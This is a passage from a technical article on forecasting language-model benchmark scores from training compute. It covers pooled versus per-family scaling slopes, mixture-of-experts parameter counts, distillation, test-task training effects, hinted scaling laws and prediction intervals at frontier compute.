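| MATH score | 51.7% | 63.3% | not tested |

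If compute is calculated from active parameters, Maverick used about half as much as Scout but scored higher. A line through the two has a slope of −1.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute, which would mean that more compute makes models worse. If compute is calculated from total parameters, Maverick used more than Scout and the slope is +1.6, twice the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated. Neither slope measures returns to scale, because Maverick also has far more experts than Scout and Meta distilled it from Behemoth during pretraining, which Meta says substantially improved quality. Behemoth's training compute, based on active parameters, is about 23 times Maverick's. A forum post, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, estimates nearly the same compute for Behemoth, 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

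Scout and Behemoth would have made a better pair, since each has 16 experts and roughly six or seven times as many total parameters as active ones. But Meta dropped Behemoth before release, according to *llama 4*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's personal site. The two remaining Llama 4 models have the same active size, so they can hardly support a trend in size.

The choice of count is less troublesome when the ratio of total to active parameters stays the same. Switching from one count to the other moves each point to the right by

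log₁₀(N_total / N_active)

The two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen3 have 10 and 10.7 times as many total parameters as active ones. Switching between the two counts therefore moves both points by about one unit on a log10 axis, and the slope between them hardly changes. In Llama 4 the ratios are 6.4 and 23.5, so the points move by different amounts, about 0.8 and 1.4 units.

Qwen3 has six dense models, which use every parameter on every token, and two mixtures of experts. The Qwen team reports that, on the same pretraining data, its mixtures match dense models with five times as many active parameters. A mixture with 3 billion active and 30 billion total parameters should therefore perform like a dense model of about 15 billion. On a dense family's plot, using the active count would understate its effective size fivefold, and using the total count would double it. The fivefold gap is well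 above the factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies, which is a reason to estimate the gap separately for each developer.

The Qwen3 flagship has 22 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND estimate it used about 30% less training compute than the dense 32B model, yet it scores 71.8% on MATH against the 32B model's 61.6%. Anyone fitting a single line to all eight Qwen3 models would have to treat that difference as noise.

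### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Developers often release each model size as both a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to do what users ask. The two versions have nearly the same 6ND because tuning uses little data compared with pretraining.

Maia Polo and colleagues treat base and instruction-tuned models as separate families and compare their estimated skills. Tuning greatly improved instruction following in every family they show, by more than the differences due to model size and training tokens. It had no consistent effect on knowledge. Their account of reasoning is inconsistent. They describe a moderate negative effect in one passage but report no clear rule in another, with some models better after tuning and some worse. The instruction-following skill rests mainly on one benchmark, IFEval, which checks, for example, whether an answer includes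 a keyword the required number of times. When their scaling law uses two skills instead of three, instruction following mixes with the other skills and the gain from tuning is no longer visible.

These results show how tuning shifts a family's level, but not whether it changes the slope. *Sloth* gives the base and tuned versions the same coefficients, so its estimated effect of tuning must be the same for a family's 8B and 70B models. If tuning helped larger models more, the fit would spread the difference over the shared coefficients and the errors.

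Fine-tuning may take a model off its family's trend, because the tuning method often varies with model size. For Llama 4, Meta discarded about half of its fine-tuning examples as too easy when tuning the smaller models, and 95% when tuning Behemoth. In Qwen3, only the smaller tuned models are distilled. A trend fitted to tuned models then combines the effect of size with the effect of a change in method partway up the size range.

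The simplest precaution is to fit separate lines to base and tuned versions. If the 8B were a base model and the 70B a tuned one, a benchmark that rewards instruction following would show a very steep slope because of the tuning, not the compute.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

6ND misses some of the computation used to train reasoning models, including reinforcement learning. Each token that a model writes during reinforcement learning takes about 2N operations to produce and another 6N to train on, or 8N in total, and D does not include these tokens. Developers seldom publish how many they used. 6ND also misses computation used to select training questions. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team had an early version of its largest model answer each question that included an image 16 times, and discarded every question that it never got right.

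That selection could also favour large models, because a model a hundred times smaller may never solve a question that the flagship solves one time in 16, and would then get no reward to learn from. The Qwen team also prefers to train its small models by distillation. These are hints that reinforcement learning improves large models more than small ones, but they don't measure the difference.

The best recent test of what such training adds, Wang and Heckel's (2026) *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, covers only two model sizes. It compared Qwen2.5-Math base models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results for the 7B model, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model, base and fine-tuned,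 on each benchmark. They first used reinforcement learning on a single solved example to teach the expected format. They then trained the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

Afterwards most of the gap was gone at both sizes. To check for overfitting, the models were trained on half the questions of one benchmark and tested on the other half, and the scores nearly matched. Only the models distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead. So, at least for these small models, a good part of the published gains from reinforcement learning comes from familiarity with the task, while distillation from a strong teacher produces a more lasting gain. Whether the same holds at 70 billion parameters or more is unknown, and the answer determines whether reinforcement learning shifts a family's trend line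 up or changes its slope.

6ND also omits the computation done when the model is used. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses about 2N operations for each token of that reasoning. Qwen3 lets the user limit the reasoning with what the Qwen team calls a thinking budget, and scores rise steadily as the budget grows. The same weights, with a single value of 6ND, can therefore produce a range of scores, so scores show a meaningful trend only at a stated budget.

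Even an equal budget can tilt the line. The easiest case to work out is repeated sampling, where a model attempts a question k times and passes if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k. On the logit scale, this multiplies the local slope by

kp / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The factor is close to 1 when p is tiny, so extra attempts raise the weakest models' scores but barely change the slope. It approaches k as p approaches 1. For example, a small model with p = 0.02 and a larger one with p = 0.1 are 1.7 logits apart. With 16 attempts each, they pass with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.81, which are 2.4 logits apart, so the slope between them rises by 44%. The figure would differ on a real benchmark, which mixes easy and hard questions, and long reasoning is not the same as repeated guessing. Still, thinking time probably changes slopes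 too.

### Training on the test task

Families also differ in how well their training prepares them for particular tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's format or subject during training. A developer might add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mix of data by its effect on benchmark results, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. This is legitimate and differs from training on leaked test questions.

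They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if newer)

where r is the score from guessing, c is the compute at which a model starts to do better than that, and θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

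Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and 600,000 worked problems before testing on GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. In a more detailed version of the regression, the remaining advantage of newer models was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU estimate is fairly precise, but the GSM8K estimate is still consistent with a gap of about 6 points in either direction.

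Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, researchers fine-tuned older models and compared them with untouched copies. The gap was much like the one between generations, and it disappeared when the copies were fine-tuned too. The second experiment changed the format of ARC and HellaSwag, which normally count the full answer a model gives the highest probability as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but a large lead appeared when the options were listed as A to D, as in MMLU. Newer models seem to be better at multiple-choice exams but don't necessarily know more.

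The adjustment changes slopes as well as levels. Before the adjustment, Pythia models scored no better than chance at any size, while Qwen 1.5 rose well above Llama 2. Afterwards, all three families followed very similar trends. Across the older models, the compute needed to rise above chance on MMLU fell from about 10^22 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP after training on 64,000 examples, and the R² of a straight-line fit in log C rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Differences in test preparation, and not only in the amount of training text, may therefore help explain the contrast between Pythia and Qwen 2 that led Maia Polo and colleagues to add their product term.

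Some differences between generations remained after the adjustment. Of five newer benchmarks, it erased the gap on two (GPQA and MuSR) and shrank the gap on a third until it was no longer significant. Newer models kept a significant lead on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, where the gaps shrank by only 19% and 33%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning data was a poor match for these tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of their fine-tuning questions had four. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Their explanation is reasonable, but real progress would also give newer models a lead on harder tests. Fine-tuning on 600,000 worked problems also probably teaches a weak model some mathematics along with the format, so the adjustment may remove part of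 a true difference.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers and aеco-author, supports this general conclusion. The paper reports fine-tuning 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order. One principal component then explained 86% of the variation in scores, and 93% within a single family. The smaller components that Ruan and colleagues interpret as reasoning and programming may therefore partly reflect differences in how models were prepared for the benchmarks.

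The intercepts are unlikely to stabilize. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a 2025 method that ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents resemble the examples only moderately, so a search for copied questions would find little. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves, in a game-theoretic model, that current benchmarks give developers no stable set of strategies, so each has a reason to keep changing how it prepares for them. Outsiders can rarely check this preparation, because most models come with no public figures on the overlap between training and test data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

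Whether to adjust for test preparation depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecast of the score a developer will announce should not adjust for it, because the next model will have been prepared too. If the aim is to estimate how much performance improves with compute, all the models should be given the same fine-tuning where their weights are open, or at least be compared on test formats that newer models have not been specifically trained on.

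### Level shifts and tilts

Each of these differences can do either kind of damage, depending on how it falls across sizes.

| Difference | An intercept can absorb it if | It changes the slope if |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and pruning | every size gains equally from a teacher | only the small sizes have one (flatter) |
| Mixture of experts | all sizes have the same ratio of total to active parameters | the ratio varies, or dense models share the line (either way) |
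| Instruction tuning | the method is the same throughout and base models have their own line | the method changes with size (either way) |
| Reinforcement learning and thinking time | the gain in logits is equal at all sizes | stronger models gain more (steeper) |
| Training on the test task | all sizes train on the same mix and score above chance | it lifts only some sizes off the floor (usually steeper) |

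A forecaster can often remove the bias in the slope by giving the models that were trained differently their own intercept, for example one for distilled models and another for the rest. But this makes the slope estimate less precise. In the Llama 3 example, the two distilled models are also the two smallest, so once they have their own intercept, the only information about the slope comes from comparisons within each group. Sxx falls from 5.4 to 1.6, which makes the standard error of the slope 1.8 times as large for the same scatter. Leaving the distilled models out gives an Sxx of 1.5, so the extra points that made the family look worth fitting on its own add almost no information about the slope.

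Data from other families can help here if the forecaster assumes that distillation improves every family's small models by a similar amount. The forecaster can then estimate that shared improvement from the pooled data, which makes the small models somewhat useful again for estimating the slope. A similar assumption is already doubtful for mixtures of experts, because estimates of the same advantage include both two and five. For reinforcement learning, nobody has published results for enough model sizes to tell whether the assumption holds.

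## How well do pooled trends predict larger models that were left out?

Researchers test a pooled trend by leaving out some models, fitting the trend to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the omitted models' results. The errors vary greatly, partly because researchers leave out different models. In some tests, they leave out the larger models in one family but keep equally large models from other developers. In others, they leave out every model above a certain amount of compute, which is much closer to forecasting a frontier model.

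### Loss with borrowed parameters

The most direct test of sharing between families uses one family's size term in the loss equation for another. Choshen and colleagues fixed A and α at values Muennighoff and colleagues had published earlier, and estimated only E, B and β from the new family. A single training run is enough for this because its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) show how loss changes with D.

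Suppose the run has N₁ parameters and the forecast is for a model with N₂ parameters at the same D. The terms in E and B then cancel from the comparison, which leaves

L(N₂, D) = L(N₁, D) − A(1/N₁^α − 1/N₂^α)

The new family supplies the first term. The improvement from extra parameters comes entirely from the old one.

| Target | Fitted on | Ratio of sizes | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1B checkpoints | 7 | under 1% |
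| OPT-175B | 30B checkpoints | 6 | 15% |
| OPT-175B | 13B checkpoints | 13 | 25% |
| OPT-175B | 8.7B checkpoints | 20 | 37% |

According to Choshen and colleagues, one set of borrowed values is good enough for most families. The clear exception is T5-Pile, whose unusual architecture gave it unusual fitted parameters.

OPT's errors are too large for a slightly wrong exponent to explain. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters lowers loss by only 0.11, whereas a 37% error on a loss of 2 is 0.74. A mismatch in measurement scale seems more likely, since the dataset records some results as loss and others as perplexity, which is the exponential of loss and therefore much larger. If OPT's results are perplexities, a value of A borrowed from loss data would be far too small, and the forecast would barely depend on model size. The errors would then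 shrink as the fitted model approached the target's size, as they do here. This explanation is speculative, but a borrowed coefficient can easily go wrong when two families report their results differently.

Fitting all five parameters to OPT's own four smallest models gave an error below 10%, so the family itself can be predicted. Choshen and colleagues also tried a deliberately pessimistic forecast, which assumed that the target would do no better than the best smaller model. Its error averaged 18% across families. Borrowing parameters to predict OPT-175B, from both 8.7B and 13B, therefore gave a larger error than this pessimistic forecast typically does.

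Choshen and colleagues suggest that an error of about 4% is the best one can expect or need from a loss forecast, because they found no widely adopted change to model design with a smaller reported effect, and because random variation between training runs can reach 3.5%. The 3.5% figure comes from repeated training runs of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, so it may overstate the noise in modern models.

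A 4% error in predicted loss is a loose standard for forecasting compute. For the Chinchilla model, 4% of the loss is 0.08, which is half of the loss above the irreducible level. Gadre and colleagues' errors of 0.7% also show that predictions can be more accurate than this when the training recipe stays fixed.

Noise is harder to avoid with released models, because one odd model can spoil a fit. In Pythia, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model made the forecast worse, although it was closer in size to the target. Choshen and colleagues tried to identify such models in advance by leaving out each size in turn and checking how well the others predicted it, but in 58% of cases, removing the model that looked hardest to predict gave the worst forecast of the actual target. They recommend using at least five models, which may be small, and discarding the first 10 billion tokens of each run. For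 OPT and Pythia, discarding those tokens reduced errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

A developer can instead train the target model itself for part of the full run. The size term is then constant, so only the effect of more tokens has to be predicted. Choshen and colleagues found that this requires up to 30% of the full run, which is a lot of compute, but the method needs no assumptions about other families or sizes.

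### Benchmark scores with one or two known siblings

Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) made the most useful comparison of different degrees of sharing for benchmark scores. For each family, they fitted each method to the smallest one or two models in the family, along with models from other families, and measured the average error on the family's remaining models. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned version from the training data, because it would have revealed too much about the base models' scores.

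The table gives average errors in percentage points for two model families on the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Qwen 2 has four sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Yi 1.5 has three, from 6 to 34 billion.

| What families share | Qwen 2, one model seen | Qwen 2, two seen | Yi 1.5, one seen | Yi 1.5, two seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept and slope on compute (complete pooling) | 9.8 | not tested | 11.0 | not tested |
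| Slope on compute | 8.7 | not tested | 2.3 | not tested |
| Nothing (own intercept and slope on compute) | impossible | 18.5 | impossible | 6.5 |
| Coefficients on size and tokens, separately for each benchmark | 5.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Coefficients on size and tokens, through three skills (Sloth) | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 (two skills) |

For Yi 1.5, a single small model was enough to remove most of the error of complete pooling. That model gave the family's offset from the average, and the other families supplied the slope. For Qwen 2, the family intercept helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the methods that treat size and tokens separately.

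In this comparison, the third row is the best evidence against separate fits. Each fit used an extra model from its family, yet the errors were two to three times those of a shared slope with one model. The targets differed slightly, because the second-smallest model had moved into the training data, leaving only larger ones to predict. But the same change applied to the methods in the last two rows, and their errors barely changed.

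A slope fitted to two small models predicts poorly when the models are close in compute. Yi 1.5's smallest models have 6 and 9 billion parameters. If they trained on the same amount of text, their compute differs by a factor of only 1.5, and Sxx (the sum of squared deviations in log10 compute) is 0.016. With a scatter of 0.1 logits, the slope has a standard error of 0.8, as large as a typical slope. At 34 billion parameters, that makes the forecast uncertain by about 0.54 logits, or 13 percentage points for a model that scores near 50%. A shared slope would have to differ from this family's true slope by about 0.8 to produce a similar error.

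Separate fits are sometimes more accurate than pooled ones. With two models seen from DeepSeek Coder, a family specialised in programming, a family-specific slope gave an error of 10.1 points, while shared coefficients on size and tokens gave 11.9. One would expect a common slope to fail first for specialised families, but a single case can't establish that.

Sloth's lead over a plain shared slope may also come partly from its flexible curve rather than its skills. The versions in the table learn the shape of the curve from skill to score, whereas the plain model uses a fixed logistic curve. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave Sloth the logistic curve too, its three-skill version had errors of 10.4 points for Qwen 2 and 3.0 for Yi 1.5, slightly worse than the plain model's 8.7 and 2.3. Similarly, in a later test by Cai and colleagues, the plain model with family intercepts narrowly beat their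 own latent-skill model. A flexible curve helps with benchmarks where scores level off, but Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to hold outside the range of the data. The number of skills also matters. With the learned curve, using one skill instead of three raises the error for Qwen 2 from 4.7 to 12.5 points.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tested their adaptation of Ruan and colleagues' method. Its curves were often too flat and underestimated larger models. When the fit included two Qwen 2 models and gave the family its own slope, the error was over 40 points regardless of the number of components. An error in a family's slope affects every component and therefore every benchmark, so compressing the scores into components does not prevent large errors if the components are forecast poorly.

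Sloth can also predict how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a question. Maia Polo and colleagues left out the largest models of the Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia families. They used seven smaller models to estimate how the chance of solving each question in a set from MATH depends on a model's skills. They then predicted each left-out model's skills from its size and number of training tokens, and used those skills to predict the share of questions it would solve in k attempts. The predicted curves followed the real ones closely. This is encouraging for forecasting what a model could do with more computation at inference, but the test covered only three models.

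### A hidden family member is not a hidden scale

In the main later test of shared slopes, Cai and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of their predictions. They predicted the scores of held-out models such as Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B, Yi 1.5 34B and Gemma 2 9B, each about four to ten times the size of the largest model from its family in the training data. They excluded other developers' fine-tuned versions of each target model from that data. Nearly all their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score.

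The intervals should have missed more often if slopes varied a great deal between families, so this result gives some support to the assumption that every family has the same slopes. But wide intervals can hide a moderate error, and those for GPQA and MuSR, two difficult reasoning tests, were very wide because scores on these tests don't follow size closely. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual models about the trend, and little came from uncertainty about the coefficients, so adding more families would narrow the intervals very little.

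Both this test and the comparison by Maia Polo and colleagues leave large models from other families in the training data. The collection they use includes Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B, so the shared curve was fitted to scores at about the scale of the hidden models. The methods only had to predict where a particular family would stand relative to that curve. A forecaster predicting a model with a hundred times the compute of any in the data has no scores near that scale. If the curve bends beyond its last point, it bends for all families at once, and the errors in these tests would not show that.

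A small error for a held-out sibling is therefore good evidence that a family's level carries over from small models to large ones, but much weaker evidence that the slope continues. Testing the slope requires holding out all models above some compute threshold, from every family.

### Predicting from a model's own scores

Ruan and colleagues split their data by compute, fitting the link between capabilities and tasks on weaker models and testing it on stronger ones. They also preregistered predictions by publishing the fitted curves, then checked them against models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted the later models' performance reasonably well. Because they published the curves first, they could not have adjusted their method to fit these models, which is hard to rule out when researchers already know the scores.

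However, these predictions use the new model's own benchmark scores, so they can be made only after its training is over. They are most useful when a further test is expensive to run.

Predicting how a finished model will do on a new task is easier because its benchmark scores already reflect its data and training. If Meta had used worse data for the 405B than for the 70B, or if the run had gone badly, the 405B's scores on standard benchmarks would have been lower, and so would the prediction for the new task. A forecast from planned size and compute would have missed the problem. That kind of forecast has to estimate the model's capability as well as how capability translates into performance on the task, and the error in estimating capability is usually larger.

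Llama 2 gives an idea of how large the extrapolation error can be. Its three models have a sum of squared deviations in log10 compute (Sxx) of 0.54, so with a scatter of 0.1 logits the slope has a standard error of 0.14. For a sibling with ten times the compute of the 70B, the forecast is uncertain by about 0.22 logits, or between 5 and 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale. This assumes that the training recipe stays the same and the trend stays linear. The extrapolation error disappears once the sibling has been trained and scored on the standard tests.

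Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on Llama 3 70B both without and with the model's benchmark scores. First they left the model out, predicted its skills from its size, training tokens and the family's intercept, and used those skills to predict how well it would complete computer code. Later they gave Sloth the model's actual scores and compared it with Ruan and colleagues' method on coding and on a test of emotional intelligence. In that comparison, the two methods had similar errors on the held-out models, although they define skills quite differently. That makes sense if most of the difficulty lies in forecasting the skills, since using the actual scores removed that step.

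### Meta's forecast of Llama 3.1 405B

Developers, unlike outsiders, can train small models specifically for the forecast. Meta did this before training Llama 3.1 405B. It used two steps to forecast the model's performance on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

The first step predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute. It took the trend across Meta's small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

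The second step, from that loss to accuracy, used both these small models and the Llama 2 family.

Only the second step pools released model families. The small models score too low to show the upper part of the curve, so this step uses the larger Llama 2 models to fill it in. It assumes that two models with the same loss on the correct answers have the same accuracy, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This is a weaker assumption than requiring Llama 2 and Llama 3 to have the same slope in compute or the same efficiency, but it could still fail if the models differ in tokenizer or in preparation for multiple-choice questions.

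The forecast covered nearly four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the finished model's score. This is one of the longest successful extrapolations of a benchmark score, but the benchmark made it easier. A model as strong as the 405B answers more than 90% of the questions correctly, and near the top of an S-curve even a sizeable error has little effect on the predicted score. An error of 0.3 logits changes the score by about one percentage point at 96% accuracy but by more than seven at 50%, so a benchmark on which the new model would score 50% would have been a harder test of the method.

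### When the small models score near zero

Small models often fail almost completely on the tests that forecasters care about most. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that laws fitted to benchmark accuracy are often unreliable, because models that score close to chance hardly constrain the fit.

If a model gets 1 answer right in 600 attempts and a sibling three times its size gets 2 right, a logistic curve through both points predicts a success rate of about 1% for a model ten times larger than the sibling. If the sibling gets 4 right, the prediction is 11%, and if it gets 6 right, 31%. A sibling with a true success rate of 0.6% could easily produce any of those three counts.

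Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic curve to the scores of the two smallest of six Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model, about 21 times the size of the larger model used in the fit, would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

They make the test easier by giving every model a hint of adjustable strength H, where zero means the original test. They use three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words. Logit mixing uses a stronger model, the teacher. At each step, it adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the smaller model's own scores, then picks a token from the total.

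Even weak models score well above zero with enough help, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the strength of the hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit all the results together:

accuracy = max(F, p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × σ(a + bx + hH))

Here x is log compute, or log parameter count for released families. F is a floor, p₀ and p₁ are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, b is the slope on scale, and h is the effect of the hint. Setting H to zero and x to the future model's size gives the forecast for the original test.

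Under the law, a hint of strength H has the same effect as increasing x by hH/b. Without hints, models in the Delphi family (trained with one recipe at many levels of compute) score near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. When the hint is the solution with half its words masked, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scores above 7%.

The slope b is also shared here, but between easier and harder versions of one test instead of between developers. It comes mostly from hinted results, and the forecast assumes that it also applies without hints. If scale helped models use hints more than it helped them solve problems alone, b would be too large.

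| Fitted on | Target and its true score | Error of an ordinary curve | Error with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, up to 10^20 FLOP | Delphi at 10^23 FLOP on GSM8K, 25.9% | 13 points too low | under 3 points |
| Delphi, up to 10^22 FLOP | the same | 12 points too low | not given |
| Two smallest Qwen2.5 models | Qwen2.5 32B on AIME, 12% | 88 points too high | 3 points |
| All families and tests, median | each family's largest model | 21 points | 4.3 points |

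The first row uses logit mixing and covers a thousandfold increase in compute. The third row averages the forecasts from truncation and masking. That average was closer to the largest model's score than the ordinary curve was in 17 of 19 comparisons.

The second row is the most surprising, because an ordinary curve missed by nearly as much over a factor of ten in compute as over a factor of a thousand. Most of the Delphi models score between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K whatever their size, presumably through lucky answers. Fitting a logistic curve without a floor to these flat scores gives too gentle a slope. The hinted law has a floor, fitted at 2.5%, so part of its advantage may come from the floor rather than the hints. When fitted to only the three smallest Delphi models, the ordinary curve overshot instead, so even the direction of its error depended on which small models were used.

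The gains are also largest where scores are near zero. For each test, Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any family that scored zero at every size or above zero at every size. That is sensible for testing a method meant for near-zero scores, but the drop from 21 to 4.3 points should not be expected on a benchmark where small models already do fairly well.

Truncation and masking are each less accurate than their average suggests. On Delphi, beyond a tenfold extrapolation, masking substantially underestimated the larger models and truncation overestimated them. The average did well because the two errors roughly cancelled, which may not happen on another test. Truncation also has trouble with very weak models, because they cannot make use of the solution text. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP score at most 12% even when given the entire solution.

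Logit mixing works better for such models because the teacher affects the answer directly. Its error on the largest Delphi model averaged 3.3 points over nine training sets of increasing size. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the largest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. Because training runs vary randomly, using only the original run at each level of compute, instead of averaging over several, raised the average error to 10.2 points. Nearly all released families offer one run per size, so forecasters using them should expect errors closer to 10.2 points than to 3.3.

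The method needs a written solution to every problem, or a teacher that can already solve it and uses the same tokenizer. When van Adrichem and colleagues used the larger models in each released family as teachers, the forecasts were poor, partly because the teachers wrote unnatural solutions that referred to the hint. Hints are hard to construct for tasks that no current model can do and that have no clear written solution, the tasks where a long-range forecast would be most valuable.

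Pooling between families is one alternative. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe how Held (2026), who introduced Delphi, forecast the accuracy of its largest model by taking the link from loss to accuracy from other developers' models, much as Meta did with Llama 2. In principle, a forecaster could combine the two approaches and fit one hinted law to many families, but that law would probably need a separate h and a separate intercept for each family. When Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME, hints mostly preserved their order. The agreement fell sharply when the models saw the full solution, so some models must benefit more from hints than others.

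## How much does the choice change a forecast at frontier compute?

Lines with different slopes can nearly coincide over a family's existing model sizes and still be far apart at the compute of the largest current training runs. According to New York Times figures quoted by Parekh, the compute used for training rose from 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. In a summary that predates GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

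Training compute does not rise with every release. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP in 2025 to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, with plans to bring 400,000 online next. A run as long as Astra's on four times as many of the same chips would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

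The calculations below take 10^27 FLOP as the target, which is an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If the model took half as much, a forecast using Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79 would be 0.24 logits too high, even with no other error.

### Predicting 10^27 FLOP from three models

The three sizes of Llama 3.1 have log₁₀ compute of 23.86, 24.80 and 25.58, with mean x̄ = 24.75 and Sxx = 1.49. We assume that their logit scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ. The target, x* = 27, is 2.25 orders of magnitude above the mean.

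A separate fit predicts

ŷ = ȳ + b̂(x* − x̄)

This forecast can miss for three reasons. The average score ȳ carries some noise, with variance σ²/n. The slope b̂ has variance σ²/Sxx, and the forecast multiplies its error by the distance x* − x̄. And the new model will have scatter of its own, with variance σ². These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

σ²[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

For Llama 3.1 the bracket is 1 + 0.33 + 3.42 = 4.75, which makes the standard error 2.18σ. The slope term, 3.42, accounts for 72% of the variance.

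With three models, only one degree of freedom remains for estimating σ, so a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, as it did for the slope, compared with about two if σ were known. The interval is then about ±28σ. If σ is 0.1 logits and the forecast is 50%, the interval runs from 6% to 94%.

Now suppose Llama 3.1 is one of ten families with similar compute levels and a common slope. Sxx adds up to 14.9 across the families, so the last term in the bracket falls from 3.42 to 0.34. Fitting ten intercepts and one slope to thirty models leaves 19 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier drops to 2.09. Together, these changes shrink the interval to ±2.7σ.

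Most of this tenfold improvement does not come from the slope. A forecaster could let all ten families keep their own slopes and share only σ, on the assumption that models scatter about equally in every family:

| What the ten families share | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval | Range for a 50% forecast if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.18σ | 12.7 | ±28σ | 6% to 94% |
| The scatter σ | 2.18σ | 2.23 | ±4.9σ | 38% to 62% |
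| The scatter and the slope | 1.29σ | 2.09 | ±2.7σ | 43% to 57% |

Assuming that model families have the same scatter (σ) is a weaker assumption than assuming they have the same slope, and it narrows the forecast interval from useless to wide but usable. Forecasters who doubt that the slope is shared should still borrow σ from other families.

The ±28σ in the first row assumes that the estimate of σ is correct, but three points sometimes fall close to a line by chance. About one time in twelve, the estimate will be less than a tenth of the true σ, and the calculated interval will be narrower than ±2.8σ. A close fit to three models is therefore poor evidence that the forecast is precise.

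Separate fits also depend heavily on individual models. The forecast at 10^27 is a weighted sum of the three models' scores, with weights of −1.01 for the 8B, 0.41 for the 70B and 1.60 for the 405B. If the 405B scored 0.1 logits too high by chance, the forecast would rise by 0.16 logits. With the shared slope, the 405B's weight is only 0.46, because its error hardly affects the slope.

### When the curve has a floor

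These numbers assume a straight line. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) likewise notes that, for loss, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the fitted runs. An unknown irreducible loss adds further uncertainty.

More runs at small scale may not be enough to fix this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026) fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples of 128 runs, using models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out because the estimates of irreducible loss varied greatly between samples. Far enough beyond the data, the difference between two extrapolated laws therefore mostly reflects errors in their estimates of irreducible loss.

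Sharing a parameter reversed the conclusion of one experiment by Lourie and colleagues. They compared Transformers that normalise the signal before each block of computation (pre-norm) with Transformers that do so afterwards (post-norm). When each design had its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested sizes and post-norm won, but when the two designs shared one, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers prefer pre-norm, partly because it led at the tested sizes and partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

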